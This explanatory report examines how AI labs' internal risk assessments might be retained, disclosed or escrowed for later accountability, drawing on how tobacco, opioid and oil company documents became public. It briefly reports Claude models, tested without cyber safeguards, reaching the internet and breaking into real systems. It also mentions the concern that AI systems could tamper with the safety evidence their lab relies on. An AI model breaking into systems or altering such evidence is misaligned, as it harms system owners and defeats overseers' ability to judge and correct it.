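# Preserving AI companies' internal risk assessments for later public accountability

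## Internal risk assessments and why later readers would want them

An internal risk assessment is a company's own written judgement of what harm its AI model could do, how likely that harm is and whether the safeguards against it suffice. The companies discussed here are the few that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. People in the field call them labs, and the term in California and New York law is "frontier developers". For each assessment, a lab also accumulates test results, drafts, dissents from staff and notes of who decided what. The assessment and these records together make up the risk file.

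Outsiders read very little of AI companies' internal risk assessments. This matters more than it would for most products because the harms that labs test for are large. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, defines "severe harm" as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. After a harm close to that size, courts, legislators and historians would ask what the lab had known beforehand. Researchers have been able to investigate what tobacco, opioid and oil companies knew because those companies' internal documents eventually became public. Whether anyone can do the same for an AI lab in 2040 depends on what the lab does with its files until then and what the law requires it to do with them.

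### What a lab writes before and after a release

The file usually starts with capability tests, which check whether a model can do something dangerous, such as guide a novice through making a known biological weapon or break into a well-defended network. OpenAI staff run automated tests on each model that the framework covers and compile the results into a Capabilities Report. If doubt remains, the company can order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by outside experts to elicit the dangerous behaviour.

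Safeguard tests check whether refusals, user monitoring and access limits stop a model that can help with a weapon from doing so. OpenAI puts the results in a Safeguards Report, which should list the ways the harm could occur, the evidence that each safeguard works, the remaining risk and any notable limits of the information. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reads both reports and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which makes the final decision. OpenAI has committed to documenting the reports, the committee's decision and its reasoning.

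Later readers may want the sign-off memos most. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the company's legal duties in California and the European Union, commits it to documenting why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". This would give later readers a dated record of what the decision-makers thought would prove them wrong.

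Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its released models and some that it only uses internally. In-house experts draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in the method and gaps in the analysis. The chief executive and a designated officer receive the draft and the criticism and decide whether the assessment is adequate. They then send the report, their decision and the criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic promises to publish a version of the report but does not promise to publish the criticism.

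Companies also review incidents after release. OpenAI investigates an incident's root cause, scope and impact, and writes a retrospective "if needed". The public usually learns of such reviews through a blog post. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Claude models, running without cyber safeguards for a test, reached the internet through a misconfiguration and entered real computer systems. It adds that an in-depth analysis was under way. The records behind such a post include transcripts of what the models did and anything staff wrote to one another when they found out.

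### What the public sees

The most familiar public document is the system card, which a lab issues alongside a new model to describe its test results and safety measures. System cards can run to hundreds of pages but are still selective. OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarise what it publishes, for example to protect intellectual property or safety. Anthropic's reasons for cutting text from its public Risk Reports include legal obligations, trade secrets, public safety and personal privacy, though it commits to disclosing that each cut exists and to sharing the final, unredacted text with at least 200 employees. In the contents page of its first Risk Report, from February 2026, Anthropic blacked out even the title of one appendix. The public knows of other documents only because the company has mentioned them. In its log of changes to its policy, Anthropic (2026) refers to an internal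 Capability Report that records shortcomings in some of its 2024 tests, and to a "comprehensive internal report" on data retention, without reproducing either.

Internal use widens the gap. Labs use their strongest models internally before releasing them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) puts this period at about six months for OpenAI's GPT-4 and at least six weeks for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected that labs would eventually keep some systems in-house permanently. Anthropic staff now make heavy use of Model 2, which the company has no current plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A system card normally accompanies a release, so for an unreleased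 model outsiders depend on whatever the lab includes in its periodic report. Anthropic also admitted it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer register gains in capability. As tests become less informative, assessments depend more on the judgement of particular people, and later readers can learn less from a published table of scores about why those people judged as they did.

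A published summary can misstate the record behind it without anyone meaning to mislead, as one well-documented case shows. In its February report, Anthropic rated as very low the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would bring about a catastrophe by automating research. The main evidence was a survey asking 16 employees whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic wrote that none of them believed it met the threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw non-public material behind that sentence. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), five respondents had at first answered otherwise, which Anthropic had already disclosed in the model's system card. Anthropic then followed up with all five, and one never answered the question directly. An accurate summary would have been that fifteen respondents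 put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer.

The miscount was small, and METR agreed with the overall rating, although it needed evidence from outside the report to do so. But nobody could have caught the error from the report and the system card alone. METR also saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressured anyone, but someone who wanted to check this in ten years would need the original messages.

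### Retention, disclosure and escrow

In an invented example, a member of a lab's safety staff writes a memo in March to the executives who will decide on a launch, estimating a one in ten chance that users will get round the model's biological-weapons safeguards within a year. In April, the lab announces the launch and describes the same risk as very low. The announcement is not necessarily dishonest, because the executives may have had better evidence than the staff member, or engineers may have fixed the weakness in between. A later reader needs the memo to find out why the two assessments differed.

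*Retention* means that the lab has kept the memo. A memo kept for twenty years on a server that no outsider ever searches still counts as retained. But without retention, even the lab may be unable to reconstruct its own past. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes how, for eleven months, a setting on Anthropic's platforms for paid human feedback switched off both the filters against biological-weapons help and the logging that would have flagged suspicious exchanges. The raw transcripts had survived, so when the company discovered the problem, it could check for misuse instead of guessing. It had a model search the transcripts, and staff then read 62 high-risk conversations that deliberate testing did not explain, along with a sample of test transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse.

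*Disclosure* means that someone outside the company, such as a regulator, an auditor, a court or the public, can read the memo. A lab can disclose a memo without retaining it. Suppose the lab shows the memo to an outside reviewer on a screen in its own office, then deletes it a year later under its ordinary schedule. The reviewer can describe the memo from memory but cannot produce it, and the lab can dispute the description. Disclosure can also be partial. Delaney and colleagues recommend a redacted summary for the public and a fuller report for regulators, with a confidential annex on how the lab guards against malicious insiders, since those details would help the insiders.

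*Escrow* means that an independent holder, the custodian, has a copy and will release it when a set condition, the release trigger, is met. The trigger might be a date, a serious accident or a judge's decision. Escrow doesn't require disclosure, because nobody outside needs to read the material before then. It doesn't require retention either, because the lab could delete its own copy after making the deposit. METR's access to Anthropic's material was disclosure under a nondisclosure agreement. As METR describes it, the arrangement doesn't provide for releasing that material later, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review itself, though it did not.

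### The memo in a lawsuit

Suppose the safeguards fail, people are hurt and their families sue. What happens to the memo then depends on several legal concepts, defined here as in American law because many of the largest labs are American.

A *litigation hold* is the duty to stop deleting relevant documents, including by switching off automatic deletion, once a lawsuit is reasonably expected. It doesn't protect a memo that was erased on a routine schedule the year before. *Discovery* is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents the other requests. The families' lawyers could request everything the lab wrote about biological risk before the launch, which would cover the memo even if they didn't know it existed.

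The lab could resist by claiming *legal privilege*, the right to withhold confidential communications with lawyers made to obtain legal advice. Privilege covers the communication, not the facts in it. If the author had addressed the memo to the lab's counsel and asked about liability, the memo might stay secret, but the test results it drew on would not become privileged by appearing there. The lab could also object that the memo contains a *trade secret*, such as a training method. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep confidential. This objection seldom keeps a relevant document from the other side altogether. Instead, the court usually issues a *protective order*, which limits who may see documents produced in discovery and what they may do with them. The lab might also *redact* the memo, blacking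 out the paragraph on training before handing it over.

So the families' lawyers may know exactly what the memo's author warned of while the public knows nothing.

### Accountability at the time and later

Accountability at the time of a release means stopping or changing a bad release before it does harm, which requires a reader with the power to act and enough time to do so. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after internal tests, it could not rule out critical hacking capabilities in its unreleased model Astra. It had reached that conclusion only the night before. Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release. For this kind of accountability, it helps if the documents keep changing, because the lab can fix gaps that a reviewer finds in a draft before it produces the final version.

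Later accountability has several uses. It can establish who knew what, since the memo's date and list of recipients show which executives had the warning before they approved the announcement. In a liability case, a court asking whether the lab took reasonable care would treat the memo as evidence that the lab could foresee the failure. The rest of the file might help the lab if it showed that the executives had responded to the memo by adding a safeguard. Later readers can also use the file to correct policy without finding anyone at fault. If the one-in-ten estimate rested on a test that missed the real weakness, other labs should stop relying on that test.

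Later readers need the documents as they stood at the time, in a form the company cannot alter afterwards, because by then the company has a stake in what they contain. When Rep. Casar's office wrote to Anthropic about its models' break-ins, the letter relied on Anthropic's own account for its chronology: a first incident in April 2026, about three months without detection, and a review that began two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. That account may well be right, but a member of Congress who has only the company's answer cannot easily check it.

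Honest revisions can also cause problems, and they are much more common than falsification. After pointing out the miscounted survey answer, METR expected Anthropic to correct the February report, so it wrote separate reviews of the existing report and of the report as it would read once corrected. METR (2026) advised readers to rely on the review of the existing report. Someone who later found only the corrected report would not know about the error. The Next Web reported that in August Anthropic raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low, because the original assessment had overlooked the feedback platforms. Both ratings are public, so anyone can follow the change. Anthropic's August report also raised the current rating for misalignment, the risk that models pursue goals their makers did not intend. Senior people had argued for and against that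 decision, and Anthropic published a higher rating than it thought its own arguments strictly required, to allow for uncertainty. A preserved record of that dispute could well reflect favourably on the company.

Companies also change the thresholds they assess models against. Anthropic used to apply its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons to AI that could "significantly help" an attacker, and now applies it to AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI regards its original framework, written largely in December 2023, as obsolete for models that can hack autonomously. Such changes may be sensible, but they mean that a memo with the finding "below threshold" is nearly useless without the threshold in force when it was written.

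One further reason has no counterpart in the tobacco or oil files. Anthropic lists, among other dangers, that AI systems used heavily inside a lab could tamper with the evidence the lab uses to judge whether they are safe. If this is possible, the models described in an assessment could alter a copy held only on the company's own systems, and the executives might not know.

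## How tobacco, opioid and oil company documents became public

Opioid company documents became public mostly through lawsuits. Lawsuits also released tobacco company documents, but the first large release was a leak. Oil company documents mostly became public in other ways. Journalists found many of the best-known ones, some of them in archives that the companies had supplied themselves. Even a successful lawsuit seldom makes many documents public on its own, because protective orders often remain in place until someone negotiates or wins the documents' release.

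### Tobacco: a leak and two settlements

The first personal injury suit against an American tobacco company was filed in 1954. For more than forty years afterwards, the industry boasted that it had never lost a case, according to *Fighting Tobacco Smoking*, a review of tobacco control. Few of the companies' internal documents became public in that time.

In May 1994, someone using the name "Mr. Butts" sent 4,000 pages of internal papers from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson to Stanton Glantz, a professor and anti-smoking activist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The source was Merrell Williams, a paralegal who had copied the papers while working at a law firm, where he sorted documents for the company's legal defence. Brown & Williamson went to court to get the papers back and lost, and the university's library put them online in 1995. Williams had access to the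 papers because of litigation, but no court had ordered their release.

The state of Minnesota and the health insurer Blue Cross/Blue Shield sued the major tobacco companies in 1994 and settled in 1998. As part of the settlement, Attorney General Hubert Humphrey III required the companies to release millions of pages, according to *Analysis of a tobacco vector and its actions in china*, a study of Japan Tobacco. The pages went into two depositories, essentially warehouses with reading rooms. One was in Minnesota. The other was in Guildford, south-west of London, and held the files of British American Tobacco (BAT), Brown & Williamson's parent company. The settlement gave the public access for ten years, according to *The “Ultimate Prize” for Big Tobacco*, a commentary on research into cigarette smuggling.

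Later in 1998, the main tobacco companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states, five territories and the District of Columbia. It required them to put their documents online, where people could read them without traveling, and to add documents they produced in later cases until 2010. The federal government also sued several of the companies for fraud under a racketeering law, and in 2006 the judge extended the requirement by ordering them to publish everything they produced in smoking and health litigation until September 2021.

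These duties applied only to companies that had signed a settlement or lost in court. Japan Tobacco had done neither, and the study of the firm lists the resulting lack of transparency among its advantages over its rivals. Companies bound by the duties could still withhold documents as privileged or confidential. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report Clearing the Smoke* reports that the researchers could not get drafts of the presentations that three companies gave to a panel of the Institute of Medicine, an expert body that advises the US government.

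### Reading the files at Guildford

Anyone could ask to read the files at Guildford, but finding something in them was hard. BAT ran the depository itself, and the only guide was a crude index. Researchers could search its descriptions of the files but not the text of the documents. *British American Tobacco and the “insidious impact of illicit trade”*, a study of cigarette smuggling in Africa, describes a file-by-file search on site between 1999 and 2001. Its researchers searched the index for African place names, the names of BAT staff and the company's euphemisms for smuggling, such as "transit" and "duty not paid". This first round found two key files, which led to the first published revelations in 2000 and 2001.

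The public gained the right to read these papers in 1998, but for about six years a researcher could miss an important memo because it was in a file with a dull title. From 2004, an online archive of electronic copies let the team search the full text, and the team continued searching by person, brand and associated company until 2007.

### The library at UCSF

The depositories and company websites had expiry dates, but a gift gave the tobacco documents a permanent home. In 2001 the American Legacy Foundation, an anti-smoking charity created and funded under the Master Settlement Agreement, gave UCSF $15 million. Half of it went to a library that opened in 2002 to preserve the 40 million pages the companies had released under the agreement.

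The library kept adding documents as the companies released more under the 2006 order, and in 2011 the Justice Department got the companies to pay UCSF a further $6.9 million for this work. The tobacco collection now holds more than 19 million documents. The wider archive, now called the UCSF Industry Documents Library, also collects documents from the drug, chemical, food and fossil fuel industries, and more than 1,000 publications have cited it.

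### Opioids: publication as a term of settlement

When states sued the opioid companies, their lawyers could copy the tobacco example. UCSF and Johns Hopkins University opened a joint opioid archive in March 2021. UCSF (2021) described its contents as documents from recent judgments, settlements and ongoing lawsuits. The archive held 3,300 documents at first, according to FDAnews' *Two Universities Launch Archive for Opioid Litigation Documents*, and more than 6 million by the end of 2025, according to the library's director (Tasker, in *UCSF Industry Documents Library 2025 Year in Review*).

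Settlements account for most of this growth. The consulting firm McKinsey, which had advised opioid makers on how to sell more, paid $573 million in February 2021 to settle with 47 states, five territories and the District of Columbia. The settlement also required McKinsey to release documents. More than 114,000 of them, written between 2004 and 2019, went into the archive, according to a UCSF announcement republished by India Education Diary. In May 2022 the archive added 1.4 million documents from Mallinckrodt, a maker of generic opioids that was then in bankruptcy. *Opioid Industry Archive Releases 1.4M Documents from Leading Opioid Maker* (Kurtzman, 2022) called this the largest acquisition of litigation documents to date. The archive will eventually hold about 4 million documents from another manufacturer, Endo.

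According to the UCSF-JHU Opioid Industry Documents Archive, a lawsuit by *The Washington Post* and *The Charleston Gazette-Mail* was one of the proceedings that made its documents public. The archive also includes documents that reporters, law firms and researchers have obtained from court records or through freedom of information requests.

### The Purdue documents

The largest release of opioid documents is still to come. Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, filed for bankruptcy in September 2019. Creditors negotiate a bankruptcy plan that a judge must approve, and Purdue's creditors included the states that were suing it, so those states could bargain for documents as well as money. Purdue Pharma (2021) promised a public repository that would start with about 13.7 million documents and eventually hold tens of millions.

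Some states held out for more, and most of them then accepted the terms set out in *Mediator's Report* (Chapman, 2021). Purdue would hand over the more than 13 million documents it had already produced in lawsuits and investigations, plus an estimated 20 million that it had gathered from the files of more than two hundred people but never produced. Those people included every Sackler family member who had sat on the board or worked at the company, which the family owned. Purdue would also give up legal privilege over fourteen categories of documents, such as lawyers' advice on marketing from before May 2014, although the public would not see these until 2025.

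None of this took effect, because in June 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled against the plan for protecting the Sacklers from lawsuits by people who had not agreed to it. The justices did not object to the repository, but it was part of the plan and so was blocked too, as the UCSF-JHU Opioid Industry Documents Archive's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains. Publication then depended on the parties reaching a new deal that again included the documents.

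The bankruptcy judge confirmed a new plan for Purdue Pharma on 18 November 2025, and it took effect on 1 May 2026, according to *Purdue Pharma completes chapter 11 restructuring*, a notice from the company's lawyers, Davis Polk. Purdue Pharma's *Eighteenth Amended Joint Chapter 11 Plan of Reorganization* (2025) has about thirteen pages on the document repository. UCSF will host more than 30 million documents, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Minnesota to receive $59M more in opioid settlement dollars* (2026). Lake County News' *$7.4 billion settlement reached with Purdue Pharma and the Sackler family* reports that certain privileged documents will follow after six years. That could put their release in 2032.

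The 14-member Purdue Public Record Disclosure Board, which includes representatives of several creditor groups, oversees the work. *Members Of Purdue Public Record Disclosure Board Named* (Sullivan, 2026), a note from Cole Schotz, a law firm with a lawyer on the board, reported the appointments on 5 May and put the collection at about 100 million pages. That may be too low, since according to the 2021 terms, the first 13 million documents alone contained more than 100 million pages. As of early December 2026, neither the board nor UCSF appears to have announced a first release.

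### Juul

The e-cigarette maker Juul's documents became public much sooner. Juul launched its product in 2015, and by 2021 it had agreed to a settlement with North Carolina that provided for the publication of company documents. UCSF and the University of North Carolina finished putting nearly 3 million documents online in 2025. That year, UCSF also added a collection of more than 2 million documents from a 2023 settlement with six other states and the District of Columbia.

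The states asked for publication as a condition of settling, and Juul agreed, so they did not have to wait for a leak or a bankruptcy. Of these companies, Juul is probably the most like an AI lab, because it was young and had kept its records digitally from the start.

### Oil: reporters, donated papers and subpoenas

UCSF opened its fossil fuel archive in 2019 with just over 1,000 documents. They came from the Climate Investigations Center rather than a settlement. The research group had collected them over two decades, according to DeSmog's *UCSF Adds Fossil Fuels To Industry Documents Library*.

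The best-known oil documents concern Exxon's own climate research in the late 1970s and the 1980s. Reporters at InsideClimate News published many of them in 2015, after interviewing former employees and searching archives. That year a team from Columbia University's journalism school and the *Los Angeles Times* worked from two collections open to researchers: historical papers that ExxonMobil had given to the University of Texas at Austin, and papers from Imperial Oil, its Canadian affiliate, at the Glenbow Museum in Calgary. In 2018 the Dutch journalist Jelmer Mommers published a confidential 1988 Shell report on the greenhouse effect.

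In 2021 the House Oversight Committee subpoenaed ExxonMobil, Chevron, BP, Shell and two business associations, and in 2022 it released some of the documents it obtained. Most of these dated from after 2015, so they added little about what the companies had known in the 1980s. The disclosure depended on the committee choosing to issue subpoenas, which the companies then had to obey. The Democrats who had led the inquiry lost the power to issue more when they lost control of the House in January 2023, though they published another batch of documents with Senate colleagues in 2024.

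Discovery came too late to explain how the Exxon record became public. American cities, counties and states began the current wave of climate lawsuits against oil companies in 2017, two years after the Exxon articles, and they quoted papers that were already public. New York's attorney general did obtain internal documents from ExxonMobil, and took the company to trial in 2019 over how it had described the costs of future climate regulation to investors. ExxonMobil won. In 2019, the DeSmog writer who had used the tobacco files to trace the funding of climate denial still only hoped that documents from discovery would reach a permanent archive.

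Tobacco litigation had meanwhile made some of this record public by accident. According to the same article, a search for "Exxon" in UCSF's tobacco collection returned about 19,000 results. Many are probably passing mentions, but they far outnumber all the documents the new oil archive held.

### How long readers waited

The gaps below are rough, because each set spans many years and a few papers came out earlier than the rest.

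| Documents | Written | Public | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown & Williamson leak | 1950s to 1980s | 1994–1995 | about 10 to 40 |
| Minnesota tobacco files | 1950s to 1990s | 1998 | up to about 45 |
| Exxon climate research | late 1970s and 1980s | 2015 | about 25 to 40 |
| Shell greenhouse report | 1988 | 2018 | 30 |
| McKinsey opioid work | 2004 to 2019 | 2022 | 3 to 18 |
| Purdue repository | 1990s onwards | not yet | 30 or more for the oldest |
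| Juul | mostly 2015 onwards | by 2025 | up to about 10 |
| House oil subpoenas | mostly after 2015 | 2022 and 2024 | under 10 |

The most quoted tobacco and oil documents became public roughly thirty years after they were written. A 1963 memo on nicotine and addiction by Brown & Williamson's chief lawyer, for example, was 31 years old when it reached Glantz. The delay is similar for Purdue's earliest OxyContin documents. The company introduced the drug in 1996, as Courthouse News notes. Earlier lawsuits have exposed some of its papers, but the full set of files from the launch is still unpublished.

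The McKinsey and Juul documents became public sooner, mainly because the states sued while the harm was recent and asked for publication when they settled. With a thirty-year wait, a memo that an AI lab wrote in 2026 would become public in 2056.

### What made an archive usable

The UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Technical Recommendations for Preserving Industry Documents Disclosed in Litigation* (2021) sets out what the library's archivists learned from two decades of preserving such documents. It is written for attorneys general and others who negotiate settlements, because many preservation problems are easier to prevent at that stage than to fix later.

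The archivists want every document in three formats. The native file, such as the original Word document or spreadsheet, keeps tracked changes, formulas and email headers, but users can alter it and may need old software to open it. TIFF files, which are plain images of the pages, are stable but can lose those features. PDFs are easy to read in a browser, but spreadsheets convert badly. The archivists also ask for a separate text file to make the words searchable. The native file matters most to anyone who wants to know who softened a warning between two drafts. The archivists also advise keeping exports from Slack, the workplace chat service, because they can include the original wording of messages that someone later edited.

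*Metadata* is information about a document, such as its author, its recipients and the dates it was created and last changed. The archivists' list for digital files has more than forty fields, including blind-copied recipients, the person whose files the document came from and a code that anyone can recompute to check whether the file has changed. Some companies had delivered documents without even a title, date or author. A memo like that may contain a clear warning but not show who received it or when. Staff can sometimes reconstruct the details by hand, but this costs money. UCSF paid $108,069 to index 207,824 pages in one project.

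The archivists would let a company black out personal information irrelevant to the case, withhold privileged communications if it listed them, and withhold trade secrets for three years at a time. The company would publish a log of its redactions with enough detail for an independent reviewer to judge each one. The attorney general would keep an unredacted copy, and any member of the public could ask for a review.

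The limits on trade secret claims had precedents. The 2006 tobacco order makes companies review such claims every three years, and Massachusetts's judgment against McKinsey requires a review after seven years. The 2021 Purdue terms were stricter in one respect, because they barred companies from redacting trade secrets in documents more than five years old. They also barred redacting the names of directors, officers and employees. But someone who challenged a redaction and lost might have had to pay the other side's legal costs, which would discourage most ordinary readers from bringing a challenge.

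Whether these collections last depends on funding. Paper can survive years of neglect in a dry room, but digital files need constant upkeep because storage fails and software becomes obsolete. The archivists point to the National Security Agency documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013. The news site The Intercept built an archive for them, but the site's parent company closed the archive in 2019, citing other editorial priorities.

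For 2.5 million documents, or about 10 million pages, UCSF estimated the full cost of processing and permanent upkeep as follows:

| Condition on arrival | Total cost | Cost per page |
|---|---|---|
| Digital, redacted and fully indexed | $3.0 million | $0.30 |
| Digital, but unredacted and poorly indexed | $5.3 million | $0.53 |
| On paper | $8.9 million | $0.89 |

Each total includes a $2.9 million endowment, whose income would pay for upkeep of about $125,500 a year. So a company that delivers its files in poor order can nearly triple the bill, and the archive has to raise the money unless the settlement makes the company pay.

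Staff time is the other limit. In 2021 the library had the equivalent of about four full-time employees, who could process some 50,000 documents a month. At that rate, Purdue's 30 million would take fifty years. The library has since sped up to roughly 200,000 documents a month, growing from about 15 million in July 2021 to over 26 million by the end of 2025. The Purdue set would still take more than twelve years at that pace, unless the repository has its own staff and budget. The 2021 terms did include a separate budget, initially funded by the Sacklers.

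### What the law required and what was luck

The law required much of this disclosure. Tobacco companies had to fill the depositories and run the websites, and McKinsey and Juul had to hand over the documents they had agreed to publish. Purdue had two separate duties, because its 2020 criminal plea agreement with the Justice Department also called for a document repository. But all of these duties came from particular cases. No general law required companies to publish what they knew about the dangers of their products, so someone had to sue or prosecute first and then insist on documents when money alone would have settled the case. Humphrey did this in Minnesota, and if the state had accepted only a payment, the depositories might never have opened to the public.

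Chance mattered most at the beginning and the end. Williams happened to have a job that gave him access to the Brown & Williamson papers, and he was willing to break the rules. Glantz's university happened to be willing to defend its copy in court. The companies' duty to publish the documents on their own websites was due to expire in 2010, but by then the documents were in a secure archive because a foundation had decided to pay for one.

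Purdue could offer emails from the 1990s only because it had kept broad preservation policies for more than twenty years. After the Supreme Court's decision, the negotiators could have dropped the repository to reach a deal faster.

The oil record depended most on chance. ExxonMobil did not have to give its historical papers to a university, and it presumably did not expect reporters to use them as they did. After that reporting in 2015, any company's lawyers would probably advise against such a gift.

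## How researchers compare what a company knew with what it said

A worrying memo set beside a reassuring advertisement proves little on its own, because a determined reader with millions of pages to search can nearly always find such a pair. The two may also concern slightly different questions, the memo's author may have changed their mind before the advertisement ran, or many colleagues may have disagreed in memos that nobody quotes. Researchers have a method that guards against some of these errors. Two studies of ExxonMobil applied it in detail, and the company's objections are a good guide to the method's weak points.

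### The method

Researchers first pick a claim narrow enough that they can tell whether a document supports or contradicts it. For example, "smoking causes lung cancer" would work, but "smoking is dangerous" is too vague, because a company could accept that smoking irritates the throat while denying that it causes cancer.

Researchers then collect dated statements on that claim, both from inside the company and from its public output. They need a rule for what to include, such as every advertisement in one newspaper that contains certain words. The rule must include documents that hurt the researcher's argument as well as those that help it.

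Researchers then code the documents, which means using written rules to sort them into a few categories, such as accepting the claim, doubting it, doing both or taking no position. They need to use the same rules for private and public documents, or they could count a scientist's "probably" as acceptance and an advertiser's as doubt. A second person codes some of the documents separately to check that the results don't depend on one reader's judgement.

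After that, the comparison is mostly counting. Testing rival explanations for any gap takes longer. The company may have changed its mind between the memo and the advertisement. Its scientists and its advertising staff may never have spoken to each other. Doubt that sounds dishonest today may have been normal at the time. The surviving memos may also be unusual.

### ExxonMobil's memos, papers and advertisements

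After reporters published Exxon's early climate research, ExxonMobil accused them of cherry-picking and challenged the public to read the documents. Supran and Oreskes (2017), two historians of science at Harvard, took up the challenge in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*. They analysed 187 documents: 32 internal documents, 72 peer-reviewed publications, 47 other publications (such as speeches and company pamphlets), and 36 advertorials (paid advertisements that read like opinion articles) from *The New York Times*. Exxon and Mobil were separate companies until 1999, a fact that later became the hardest point in the dispute.

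The main claim was that global warming is real and that humans cause it. The authors marked each relevant passage as endorsing this claim outright, endorsing it implicitly (for example, by taking for granted that greenhouse gas emissions warm the planet), or doubting that warming was happening or that humans were responsible. They then used these marks to give each document one overall label: "acknowledge", "acknowledge and doubt", "reasonable doubt", "doubt" or "no position".

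The "reasonable doubt" label guarded against hindsight. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, first concluded in 1990 that global warming was real and in 1995 that humans were causing it. The authors therefore excused doubt about warming itself in documents up to 1990, and doubt about the human role in documents up to 1995. They considered these dates generous to the company, since many scientists had reached the same conclusions earlier.

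One author coded every document, and both authors separately coded a random sample of 36. Their overall labels matched for 89% of the sample. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for matches that occur by chance and equals 1 when coders always agree, was 0.85.

| Type of document | In the sample | Took a position | Acknowledged human-caused warming | Any other position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
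| Peer-reviewed publications | 72 | 47 | 39 (83%) | 8 (17%) |
| Internal documents | 32 | 20 | 16 (80%) | 4 (20%) |
| Other publications | 47 | 35 | 23 (66%) | 12 (34%) |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 3 (12%) | 23 (88%) |

Of the 26 advertorials that took a position, 21 (81%) expressed only doubt, while only one peer-reviewed publication did. In a typical advertorial from 1997, Mobil wrote, "We still don't know what role man-made greenhouse gases might play".

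The 80% figure for internal documents depends heavily on the allowance for reasonable doubt. Without it, only 3 of 18 internal documents simply acknowledged human-caused warming, while 11 both acknowledged and doubted it and 4 only doubted it. A 1982 Exxon briefing shows why the allowance matters. It reported "no unambiguous scientific evidence that the earth is warming", but estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would cause about 1.3 to 3.1°C of warming. The two statements are compatible because the briefing predicted an effect that nobody could yet detect. The gap between private and public statements remains under the stricter count, with 14 of the 18 internal documents (78%) acknowledging human-caused warming at least in part, compared with 5 of the 26 advertorials (19%).

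The researchers coded two other claims. Doubt that warming can be solved appeared in 64% of the advertorials, compared with 9% of the internal documents and 3% of the peer-reviewed publications. The evidence for a difference was weaker on whether warming is serious. Of the 21 advertorials that took a position, 13 expressed only doubt, but the differences among the four types of document had a p-value of 0.11, meaning that chance alone would produce differences at least that large about one time in nine if the types did not really differ. The researchers called these differences significant, but they do not meet the usual cut-off of one in twenty.

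The p-value for the main claim was less than one in a trillion, but this exaggerates the certainty because the test treats every document as independent evidence. One scientist, Haroon Kheshgi, co-wrote 52 of the 72 peer-reviewed publications, and a small public affairs staff presumably produced the advertorials.

Supran and Oreskes concluded that ExxonMobil had contributed to climate science and published the results, but had told the general public something else. Half of the peer-reviewed publications had 21 citations or fewer, while the advertorials ran in a newspaper with millions of readers. Some advertorials were misleading regardless of what the company knew. One from 2000 used a graph of past temperatures in the Sargasso Sea to play down the human contribution to warming. Lloyd Keigwin, the scientist who had produced the data, called this "very misleading", because one part of the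 Atlantic cannot represent the whole planet.

### Scoring the company's forecasts

Coding documents can show that Exxon's scientists accepted human-caused warming, but not how well they understood it. For *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes searched the company's internal documents and peer-reviewed publications for temperature forecasts. They found 16 in 12 documents: seven memos from 1977 to 1985 and five papers from 1985 to 2003. Company scientists had produced 12 of the forecasts, mostly with academic colleagues, and had taken the other four from outside research.

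The researchers digitised the graphs and measured the rate of warming in each forecast, from its year of publication to 2019 or to its final year if that was earlier. They compared this rate with observed warming and counted a forecast as consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero. Ten of the 16 forecasts met this test, while two predicted too much warming and four too little.

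A good climate model can fail this test if people burn more or less fuel than the forecaster assumed. The second test corrects for that by using radiative forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases trap, in watts per square metre:

implied warming per doubling of CO₂ = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

The 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Where a document gave only carbon dioxide levels, the researchers calculated the change in forcing as 5.35 × ln(later level ÷ starting level). Twelve of the 16 forecasts passed this test.

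They also gave each forecast a skill score, which compares its errors with those of a forecast of no warming. A perfect forecast scores 100%, and one no better than the no-warming forecast scores zero. The company's 16 forecasts averaged 67% on temperature over time, and those from its own models averaged 72%. Eighteen academic and government forecasts from the same era averaged 69%, and those that the NASA scientist James Hansen gave Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

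The match between Exxon's forecasts and those of outside scientists is better evidence of what the company knew than the forecasts' accuracy, which might have been luck. The match suggests that Exxon's staff had reasons that other experts shared. Their forecasts were also about as uncertain as the academic ones, and none of their ranges included zero human-caused warming. In 1999, however, the chief executive, Lee Raymond, dismissed climate projections as resting on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". Company documents from 1979 to 1985 had estimated that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000, give or take five years, but in 2004 ExxonMobil was still telling the public that scientific uncertainty limited what anyone could conclude about the human role.

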